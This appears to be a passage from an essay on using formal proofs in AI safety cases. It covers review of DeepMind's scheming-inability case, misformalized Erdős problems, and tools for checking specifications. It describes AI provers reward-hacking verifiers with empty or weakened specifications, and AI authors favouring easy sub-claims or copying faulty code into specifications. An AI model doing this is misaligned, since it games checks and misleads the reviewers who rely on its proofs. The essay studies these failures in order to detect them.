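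Diemert, Shortt and Weber (2024), in *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?*, studied the methods practitioners use and the obstacles they face. Barrett and colleagues note that at most two of the study's 19 participants named Assurance 2.0, the method that Bloomfield and Rushby recommend. They conclude that practitioners have significant doubts about whether anyone can reliably quantify confidence in a safety case.

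The distrust of numbers is mildly encouraging, because people who question a precise-looking percentage may also question a theorem. But a study of how people work cannot show how many problems reviewers miss or whether a proof would influence them.

Careful review of an AI safety case is possible, but it takes a lot of work. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes how six people examined Google DeepMind's argument that a model was incapable of scheming, or secretly working against its developers. Each spent about one day a week on it for three months, which adds up to about four months of full-time work. They read the argument independently, checked its logic, and then developed the three most promising arguments against it in the same structured form. Reviewers who have to build an opposing argument can't simply accept the original, so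 this method might also keep them from trusting an argument too much because it contains an impressive proof, though the review did not test that.

### Proving what is easy

Machine-learning researchers have long complained about authors who use mathematics for show. *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* (Lipton and Steinhardt, 2018) describes "spurious theorems", which authors add to give their experiments more authority even though the theorems do not support the main claims. Lipton recalls an experienced colleague advising that a paper needed more equations. The equivalent in a safety case would be a true theorem about a minor danger, placed where readers would take it as support for the whole case.

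An author can leave a risk out of a proof without being cynical. Murray and van Oorschot report that almost all large proofs that a system leaks no information cover only leaks through stored data and omit leaks through timing, which are harder to model. Trying to prove such a theorem can even make the system worse. To make their proof possible, seL4's developers introduced a new scheduler, the part of the kernel that decides which program runs when. They acknowledged that it might create timing leaks, which the proof could not detect.

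In another case, researchers added a message to WireGuard, a protocol for encrypted connections, so that they could analyse the protocol with standard techniques. Their proof was about this modified version. Outsiders could not easily tell whether the extra message stopped a real attack or only made the proof easier.

Paper safety, the rubber-stamping of decisions, is a broader version of this problem. The term became prominent through Charles Haddon-Cave's 2009 review of the loss of an RAF Nimrod aircraft over Afghanistan, in which 14 people died. The Nimrod had a safety case, but Haddon-Cave found that the people who prepared it had widely assumed the aircraft was safe anyway. In *Probative blindness and false assurance about safety*, Rae and Alexander (2017) use "probative blindness" for safety work that reassures people without justification, and find it both in past accidents and in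 everyday practice. Formal proof was not the problem with the Nimrod, and paper safety can arise from any kind of evidence if people collect it to confirm a decision they have already made.

Feakins and colleagues see the same risk in AI safety cases that rely on tests at release. They contrast these cases with aircraft engines, which are safe because of decisions engineers made throughout development rather than because the aircraft didn't crash in tests. In one AI safety case, they found evidence directly beneath a claim that the system posed no risk of novel cyberattacks, with no argument connecting the two. They also report that none of the AI safety case research they list had gone through formal peer review.

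Their remedy is to list the hazards first, decide how to remove or reduce each one, and keep the list up to date for as long as the system is in use. They doubt that formal methods can cope with large general-purpose neural networks, but a proof about the code around a network can be the kind of evidence they want. For example, engineers make a system safer by design if they decide early on that every insulin dose must pass through a cap and prove that it does, but not if they just look for something to prove the week before release.

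### A task that invites one answer

Ryan Greenblatt has a different objection, which better engineering might not fix. *Focus transparency on risk reports not safety cases* (2025) argues that writing a safety case has "bad epistemic effects" because it asks researchers to argue that a model is safe. Greenblatt thinks the company would very likely continue even without a good argument, and would want the safety case to make the company look as good as possible. Greenblatt would prefer a risk report that compiles the evidence for and against danger, including incidents, staff interviews and questions on which there is too little evidence, and that includes comments from independent experts.

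Feakins and colleagues see this as support for their view, since they also want developers to collect evidence about risks. They are right that a good safety case would contain much of what Greenblatt asks for. However, a company that wants a favourable result can still pressure the people who list the hazards.

Greenblatt considers the reply that developers should have to show that their systems are safe. A report that finds no strong evidence of danger may sound like permission to go ahead, especially since companies can avoid looking for such evidence. Greenblatt agrees that the burden of proof should be on developers, but expects that emphasizing safety cases would mostly produce bad ones. He would accept a safety case as one part of a risk report, where others could criticize it.

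Joshua Clymer, who has written several AI safety cases, gives the best argument on the other side in *Should the AI safety community prioritize safety cases*. Clymer expects safety cases to be valuable mostly because they lead to clearer thinking. Working on them drew his attention to problems too rare to appear in tests but common enough to appear in use. Even so, Clymer thinks risk reports are the better approach for now. He is drawing on his own experience, and his article quotes an earlier paper by Buhl and others that found little empirical evidence that safety cases work.

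Switching to risk reports does not prevent omissions either. Anthropic's first risk report was 104 pages long, but the commentary *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* complained that some risks were conspicuously missing and suggested adding a section called "Risks Not Considered". The insulin safety case would also benefit from such a section.

Greenblatt's concern may apply even more to proofs than to tests. A failed test produces a result that somebody could report, but a failed proof attempt may mean either that the system is unsafe or that the proof is just too hard. Developers can then weaken the specification until they can prove that the system meets it, and readers see only the successful proof. Developers could reduce this problem by also listing the properties they tried and failed to prove.

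Proofs also take time. Proving the 2012 theorem about information leaks in seL4 took 3.5 years of one person's work, roughly ten times as much as the external review of DeepMind's safety case. Hatfield-Dodds would rather developers spent such time asking what could go wrong. This argument is strong if nobody has yet made a thorough list of the dangers, but weaker if they have and the property they want to prove covers one of the worst.

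### What people learn from attempting a proof

Defenders reply that attempting a proof is itself a good way to find out what could go wrong. One of Murray and van Oorschot's examples is a protocol from 1978, the Needham-Schroeder public-key protocol, which lets two parties confirm each other's identity by exchanging secret random numbers. Gavin Lowe used formal methods to find and fix a flaw that had survived for about 17 years. Suppose the parties are a customer and a bank, and a dishonest shop wants to impersonate the customer:

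1. The customer contacts the shop and sends a name and a random number, encrypted so that only the shop can read them.
2. The shop decrypts the message, encrypts it again for the bank, and sends it on. The bank thinks the customer wants to connect.
3. The bank replies with the customer's number and a new number of its own, encrypted for the customer. The shop can't read this reply, but forwards it.
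4. The customer, who was expecting a reply from the shop, decrypts it and sends the bank's number to the shop as confirmation. The shop passes this number to the bank, which now accepts the shop as the customer.

If the bank includes its own name in its reply, the customer can see that something is wrong and stop. Once the designers fix the flaw, users are safer even if none of them reads the formal analysis.

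A proof attempt can expose flaws even if it is never finished. Murray and van Oorschot quote a researcher named Shapiro, who thinks that code becomes more robust mostly because attempting a proof forces people to understand the problem rigorously, and much less because they complete it. The examples do not show that proof attempts find more flaws than equal time spent on testing or threat modelling.

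Defenders also argue that a proof forces its authors to write down their assumptions. This helps the authors, but it protects users only if somebody compares those assumptions with the real system. Some assumptions also remain hard to see. Khakpour and colleagues proved that one program on an ARM processor cannot leak information to another. Their model describes registers and memory but has no clock, so the proof applies only to attackers who cannot measure time. To discover this, a reader has to notice that a clock is missing from a model of about 7,000 lines.

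Klein says the seL4 proof takes 7,500 lines of C code "out of the equation", but how much this helps depends mostly on how the reader uses the time saved. Suppose a reviewer has 100 hours and, without a proof, would spend 60 on the code and 40 on everything else. With the proof, the reviewer can spend nearly all 100 hours on the specification, the hardware and the people who will use the system. If the reviewer stops after 40 hours, those parts get the same attention as before, though the proof may still cover the code better than 60 hours of reading would. But if the proof makes the whole argument look so rigorous that the reviewer stops after 20 hours, the unproved parts get half the attention they would have had without it.

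The aviation rules in DO-333 address part of this problem by making developers justify every assumption behind a proof. A reviewer of an AI safety case could similarly ask for a short, plain-language statement of the worst thing that could happen while the theorem remained true. For the insulin cap, the statement would say that a patient could die because the software sent no insulin, which a manager could understand without reading the proof.

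## What happens when AI systems write the proofs and the argument?

The proof about information leaks in seL4 took years, but AI systems can now settle some research-level questions in less than a day, with proofs that a machine can check. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes a test on 68 unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. AI systems had a budget of $300 per problem to write a proof or disproof in Lean. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra disproved one conjecture in 15 hours for $218 and proved another in 16 hours for $247. With more attempts and larger budgets, it settled five. An OpenAI model also settled Erdős's unit distance conjecture with an 18-page proof. The Lean version was 1.2 million lines long, mainly because Lean's library lacked a deep result that the proof relied on.

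Lean checks the 1.2 million lines, so nobody has to read them all. A person still has to read the statement at the top and decide whether it is a faithful formalization, one with the same meaning as the informal statement. This is slow work. Feng, Mao and colleagues (2026) report in *Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization* that experts spent about eight months of working time comparing 460 formal statements with their sources, phrase by phrase, or about three statements per working day.

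If AI systems make proofs easy to produce, the hard part of a safety case will be choosing which claims to prove and checking that the formal statements match those claims.

### Eight easy proofs

Suppose an AI system drafts a safety case with ten sub-claims that must all hold. A reviewer has 0.5% doubt about each of eight and 15% doubt about each of the other two. The total doubt is at most

8 × 0.5% + 2 × 15% = 34%

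The AI system then proves the eight easy sub-claims. Even if the proofs remove all doubt about them, the bound falls only to 30%. The developers can truthfully say that 80% of the sub-claims are proved, but the proofs have removed only about 12% of the doubt. Proving just one of the two doubtful sub-claims would have lowered the bound to 19%, with only 10% of the sub-claims proved. Splitting each easy sub-claim into ten lemmas would raise the proved share to 98% but leave the bound at 30%.

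An author rewarded for proofs has a reason to stop after proving the first eight sub-claims. The two doubtful ones may also be the hardest to state precisely. For the insulin system, these might be the claims that doses under the cap are harmless and that future patients will resemble those in the trials.

If developers ask for twenty drafts and keep the one with the largest share of proved sub-claims, they will tend to pick a draft that splits the easy part of the argument into many small sub-claims. This can happen without any intent to deceive or preference for easy claims.

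An author can also depart from the original claim by weakening the statement to be proved. Suppose an AI system cannot prove that glucose never falls below 4, but succeeds after adding "in patients who do not exercise". Mathematicians add conditions like this all the time, and Claude arrived at lean-zip's one-gigabyte limit in much the same way. The change is misleading if the English sentence in the safety case stays the same.

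The choice of definitions can also make a proof easier. If "overdose" means a dose above the cap, one line of code is enough to prove that the software never gives an overdose, even if the cap is ten times too high.

### Training on proofs

*Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, a 2026 study, trained a model by rewarding it when its programs passed the verifier for Dafny, a programming language with built-in support for proofs. The model's outputs soon collapsed into short, repetitive programs. Some specifications were so weak that a trivial program satisfied them. Others came with a helper function that already computed the answer, so the model could earn full reward by calling it. The verifier correctly accepted these programs because they met their specifications.

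The problem can be worse if the model also writes the specification. A specification that requires only a condition that is always true will pass, while a serious attempt with one mistake will fail. A model rewarded for passing may therefore learn to write empty specifications. *SpecRL* (2026), a method for training models to write specifications, gives no reward if the specification is empty, or if the model changes the program or assumes what it was supposed to prove.

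These safeguards catch only the crudest cases. For example, "The dose is at most *C*" is not empty, but software that always sends a dose of zero satisfies it. The experiments used models in training, so they do not show how often a finished model would weaken a statement when asked for a safety case.

### Erdős problem 124

In November 2025, Harmonic's AI system Aristotle proved a statement of Erdős problem 124 in Lean. The problem had been open for about 30 years. In *Erdos 124 AI Solution* (Nguyễn, 2025), an online discussion among Lean users, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard wrote that somebody who knew the problem should confirm that the formal statement was right before anyone got excited.

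Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that collects Erdős's problems, replied that Erdős had posed two versions of the problem. Aristotle had proved the easier one, which left out a hypothesis and came from two fairly obscure problem collections published in 1997. The proof did not seem to bear on the harder version, which came from a 1996 paper. Bloom speculated that Erdős might have meant the harder version in 1997 and written it down wrongly.

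In *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026) call this a misformalization. Bloom called it a correct formalization of a problem that Erdős had asked in at least one source. They are judging faithfulness against different things, because the Lean statement matched a published text but perhaps not what Erdős meant. A reviewer who compared it only with the 1997 text would have approved it. The unexpectedly short proof was a better clue to the possible mismatch. If an AI system quickly proves a claim that people thought was hard, a reviewer should check the statement again before treating the problem as solved.

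Erdős stated some of his problems ambiguously, and Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that Bloom had to work out the most sensible version. Problem 728 shows how much can depend on that. As *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) explains, it concerns whole numbers with

*k* = *a* + *b* − *n*, where *a*! × *b*! divides *n*! × *k*!

and asks how large *k* can be. If you choose *a* = *n*, then *k* = *b*. The two products are identical, so the first divides the second, and *k* can be as large as you like. That answer is correct but uninteresting. One way to rule it out is to require *a* and *b* to be smaller than *n* by at least some fixed proportion. Somebody has to notice that the problem needs such a condition, and Lean cannot do that.

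### Faults in formal statements

Ammanamanchi and colleagues audited five collections of Lean problems used to test AI provers. They ran automatic checkers on 13 versions of these collections, with about 10,000 problems in total. The checkers gave 4,833 warnings, and in 398 cases they proved that something was wrong. These counts do not give an error rate, because the same problem can appear in several versions and many warnings may be harmless. Half of the 398 cases came from one collection that entered its problems as axioms, so a prover could "prove" them by citing them.

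The kinds of mistake are more informative than the totals:

| Mistake | Example from the audit | A similar mistake for the insulin system |
|---|---|---|
| Missing condition | A theorem about finite-dimensional spaces leaves out "finite-dimensional" | A theorem about adults leaves out "adult" |
| Missing part | A problem asks for an inequality and for when the two sides are equal, but the Lean version has only the inequality | The specification limits high doses but not low ones |
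| Contradictory conditions | A number has to be the smallest period of a sequence, but Lean counts zero as a period, so no positive number qualifies | The theorem covers only patients whose glucose is both below 4 and above 10 |
| Unexpected arithmetic | For natural numbers in Lean, 2 − 3 = 0 | A patient whose glucose is 3 counts as "0 above" a target of 5, the same as a patient exactly on target |

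Some of these mistakes make a problem impossible to prove. Ammanamanchi and colleagues picked 20 unprovable statements and corrected them. Two AI provers had solved none of the originals, but after the corrections one solved three and the other solved two. Other mistakes make a problem easier and raise the provers' scores. These are more dangerous in a safety case, because the developers get a valid proof and have no obvious reason to recheck the statement.

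Specifications for programs have similar faults. *claimcheck* (Amster, Baker and colleagues, 2026) cites a benchmark of verified programs. The benchmark's makers read the specifications by hand and found about a tenth too weak and another sixth poorly translated from the task.

### When the program is wrong

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, tested the specifications that AI models write for faulty programs. They collected 1,403 C programs that people had written for programming contests, of which 903 gave wrong answers. Three models each received a contest problem and a program, without being told whether the program was correct, and wrote a specification. A verification tool then tried to prove that the program satisfied the specification, which should fail if the program is faulty and the specification is faithful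 to the contest problem.

Only about a quarter of the faulty programs got a usable specification that appeared faithful in tests. That figure may be too low because the models ran with reasoning mode turned off, and because the automatic method could not reliably classify 42% of GPT-5.5's usable specifications, some of which may have been faithful.

Few of the faulty programs passed verification: 83 with GPT-5.4-mini, 69 with DeepSeek-v4-pro and 33 with GPT-5.5. For each model, more than half of the specifications in these cases repeated the program's mistake, including 27 of the 33 with GPT-5.5. The others were too weak to expose the mistake.

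Copying a program's formula into its specification can make the proof easy, as one of the correct programs shows. The program uses the formula 2*n*(*n* − 1) + 1 to count the cells in a diamond-shaped pattern, which starts as a single cell and gains a ring of neighbours at each step. When GPT-5.5 was given only the program, it wrote the same formula in the specification, and the proof was immediate. When it was also given the problem, it described how the pattern grows. That specification may be more faithful to the problem, but the tool could not prove that it agreed with the formula. If the formula in the program had been wrong, the copied specification would have been wrong too, and the proof would still have worked.

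Similarly, suppose the insulin software mistakenly capped doses at 2*C*, where *C* is the intended cap. A model that took its specification from the code could prove that every dose is at most 2*C*.

A reviewer can use these counts to estimate how much a successful proof should reduce doubt. GPT-5.5's specifications let 126 of the 500 correct programs pass (25.2%) and 33 of the 903 faulty ones (3.7%). Suppose the reviewer has 15% doubt that a similar program is correct. After a pass, Bayes' rule gives

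P(faulty | pass) = (15% × 3.7%) / (15% × 3.7% + 85% × 25.2%) ≈ 2.5%

With GPT-5.4-mini, the same calculation gives 10%. The verification tool reports success the same way in both cases, but a pass from the smaller model is much weaker evidence.

These rates come from contest programs and may not hold elsewhere. Still, in the example with ten sub-claims, lowering the doubt about one difficult sub-claim from 15% to 2.5% would lower the bound from 34% to 21.5%, much more than eight flawless proofs of the easy ones would. But GPT-5.5 failed on three-quarters of the correct programs, so an author rewarded for the number of proofs would still earn more by proving the easy sub-claims.

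Letting the models revise their specifications helped only a little. For faulty programs, the average success rate rose from about 25% to 29.5%. GPT-5.5's specifications were best after the first revision and then got worse. When a proof fails, either the program or the specification may be at fault. If the program is at fault but the model revises the specification instead, it can change a faithful specification until it agrees with the faulty program.

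### Translating back into English

One way to check a formal statement is to translate it back into ordinary language. Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett (2026), in *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, tried this with 227 rules from Texas traffic and wildlife law:

1. An AI model translates a rule into logic.
2. It translates the logic back into English, without access to the original rule.
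3. It translates this English version into logic again.
4. A solver checks whether the two formulas are logically equivalent.
5. If they are not, a model decides which translation went wrong and repairs it, up to three times.

Without repairs, the two formulas agreed for 45–67% of the rules, depending on the model and the area of law. With repairs, this rose to 79–95%. Amrollahi and colleagues also used a separate language model to compare the original rules with the English from step 2. Across all the methods they tried, this model flagged a serious difference in meaning for about 16% of the rules that had passed and 29% of those that had failed. The model can make mistakes, but the gap suggests that agreement between the formulas is some evidence of a faithful translation.

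The solver's check cannot be conclusive, because it compares the two formulas with each other and not with the original rule. Suppose the rule says "stop if the light is red and nobody is directing traffic", and the first formula omits the second condition. The English version of that formula will probably omit it too, as will the second formula, so the two formulas will match despite the error. Amrollahi and colleagues warn against using such translations in safety-critical applications, including safety case documentation, unless a qualified expert has reviewed them independently.

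Amster and colleagues' tool, claimcheck, checks a formal specification against the original requirement. One model describes the specification in English without seeing the requirement, and a second model compares that description with the requirement. If the first model saw a requirement to sort a list, it might describe sorting even if the specification never mentions it. In one example, the requirement was to remove the front element of a list. The first model reported that the specification kept everything except the last element, so the second model could easily see the mistake.

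Amster and colleagues tested claimcheck on 3,234 pairs of requirements and formal statements in four languages. It scored 88–93%, averaging the share of faithful statements it accepted and the share of unfaithful ones it rejected. A model that simply saw both texts and answered yes or no scored 8.2 to 9.8 points lower. Giving that model claimcheck's list of harmless rewordings and common mistakes reduced the gap to 4.2–6.0 points. In a variant where the judge also saw the formal statement, the strongest judge scored almost no higher than a single question with the same list.

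Most of claimcheck's improvement over the simpler method, the model with the list, came from fewer false alarms. In Lean, claimcheck caught 88.4% of the unfaithful statements, while the simpler method caught 95.9%. For a safety case, missing a wrong statement is usually worse than raising a false alarm, so the simpler method might be the better choice. Many of the errors in the test were artificial and easy to spot, such as a theorem turned into its opposite, and a weakened safety claim would probably be subtler.

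Amster and colleagues also cite research in which AI judges favoured their own output. This is a good reason to have one model write a statement and a different one check it.

### Trying numbers and replacing the conclusion

Mei and Douglas (2026), in *Beyond LLM Judge*, add two mechanical checks to the opinions of AI models. The numerical check puts numbers into a statement to see whether it holds. It found a fault in a theorem about approximating functions, which implied that some fixed number *C* satisfies

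*z* ≤ *C* × *z*²

for every *z* between 0 and 1. At *z* = 0.001, *C* has to be at least 1,000, and smaller values of *z* need an even larger *C*, so no fixed number works. The Lean version was a faithful translation of a false statement, and every AI judge in the comparison accepted it.

The other check detects vacuous theorems by replacing the conclusion in a finished proof with a meaningless placeholder. If the proof still works, it could prove anything, most likely because the theorem's conditions contradict one another.

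This exposed a fault in a theorem about the points where a certain function equals zero. The source lists these points by distance from the origin, but the Lean version listed them by horizontal coordinate. No such list can exist, because the horizontal coordinates get arbitrarily close to zero, so no point can come first. Again, all the AI judges had accepted the statement.

Mei and Douglas combined these checks with AI review, including translation back into English, and tested the method on three sets of statements:

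| Set of statements | Wrong statements among those accepted: combined method | The same for GPT-5.5 alone | Correct statements flagged: combined method | The same for GPT-5.5 alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identities for special functions | 4.8% | 15.7% | 45.1% | 17.6% |
| Graduate-level problems | 1.9% | 4.4% | 38.4% | 11.4% |
| Undergraduate problems | 9.2% | 14.8% | 14.7% | 8.0% |

The combined method let through fewer wrong statements on all three sets but raised many more false alarms. Mei and Douglas accept the false alarms because AI agents can handle the simple cases and leave the difficult ones to experts. The rates also depend on the share of wrong statements in each set, which was more than half in two of them.

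Neither mechanical check would reveal that the insulin argument leaves out underdoses, because any numbers you try will satisfy min(*d*, *C*) ≤ *C*, and the proof of this inequality does use the conclusion.

### AI systems that look for defeaters

Looking for an absurd system that satisfies the specification can reveal that kind of gap. Amster and colleagues describe AlphaVerus, a tool that automates this search. An AI model tries to write a trivial program that meets the specification, and if it succeeds, the specification is probably too weak. For the insulin cap, it might well write software that always sends zero.

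Researchers also use AI models to suggest defeaters for whole safety cases. According to *Automating Quality Assessment with NLP of LLM-Generated Defeaters* (2026), existing studies have not systematically evaluated the quality of these suggestions. The paper cites a comparison that found AI output "relatively good", but not good enough to certify critical systems without human intervention.

Feng and colleagues measured a related ability on formal mathematics. GPT-6 Astra judged whether statements were faithful with an average accuracy of 93% across faithful and unfaithful statements. But it found every defect in only 34.3% of the defective statements, and in only 4.5% of those with two or more defects. An author who fixes every defect the model lists will therefore often leave another behind. The reviewer should recheck the whole statement after each correction, not just the parts that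 changed.

The models also tended to guess when they lacked information. Feng and colleagues removed the surrounding text from some problems, which made it impossible to tell whether the formal statement was faithful. GPT-6 Astra identified this problem only 28% of the time. It usually made an assumption and gave a definite answer, although it judged nearly all the same statements correctly when given the missing text. If a safety case does not say whether a limit of 10 units applies to each dose or to each day, an AI reviewer might choose one reading without mentioning the other.

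### What is known about AI-written safety cases

Nearly all of this evidence comes from mathematics and software. Direct studies of AI-written safety cases, or of assurance cases more generally, mostly test whether models can produce the right kind of document. *An Agentic RAG and Evaluation Framework for Assurance Case Generation* (2026) reports that most methods rely on what a model learned in training rather than on documents about the product. The resulting arguments have the correct form but may be unsound or factually wrong. *Evaluating Assurance Cases as Text-Attributed Graphs for Structure and Provenance Analysis* (2026) finds that AI-written cases connect their claims in a different pattern from human-written ones, though this difference alone does not make them worse.

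Nobody seems to have tested whether AI systems that write safety cases come to favour claims that are easy to prove. Researchers could give several systems the same product and list of dangers, then reward some for the number of sub-claims they prove and others for how much they reduce an independent reviewer's doubt. They could then compare which sub-claims each group works on.

The problem could be worse in safety cases than in mathematics. A contest problem comes with test cases, and mathematicians can usually agree on the correct statement of a theorem, but there is no such standard for "safe enough for these patients". However, a safety case may contain only a few important formal statements, so experts could read each one far more carefully than anyone reads a collection of 5,000 problems.

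### Choosing the statements before the proofs

People can prevent some of this drift if, before an AI system starts, they decide exactly what it must prove. Of the 68 problems in Epoch AI's test, 50 already had formal statements in a public collection from Google. AI wrote the formal statements for the other 18. Epoch AI reviewed these, but acknowledged that its staff were not Lean experts and sought further review. A checker that Lean's developers designed to resist cheating then tested each submission.

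Mei and Douglas also check and freeze each statement before their AI agents try to prove it, and they keep a log of corrections. For another Erdős problem, number 367, Boris Alexeev used Aristotle to write the Lean proof but formalized the final statement by hand "to guard against AI exploits" (quoted in Feedbagel's *AI-Assisted Mathematical Problem Solving*). The whole formalization took two to three hours.

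Freezing a statement stops the author from weakening it during the proof, but the statement may have been wrong from the start. The weaker version of problem 124 came from Erdős's own writing, long before Aristotle worked on it. The author could also still pick only easy statements. To prevent that, the developers could freeze the whole list of sub-claims and record an independent reviewer's doubt about each one. In the example with ten sub-claims, they would then have to report that the doubt had fallen from 34% to 30%, and the two unproved sub-claims would stay on the list.

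Sometimes an author has a good reason to change a statement, because attempting a proof often reveals a forgotten condition. The author could then rewrite the English claim to match and let somebody else approve the change. At the pace of Feng and colleagues' experts, one person could check ten statements in less than a week. A real safety case would take longer, because somebody would also have to read every definition that a statement about "dose" or "harm" depends on.
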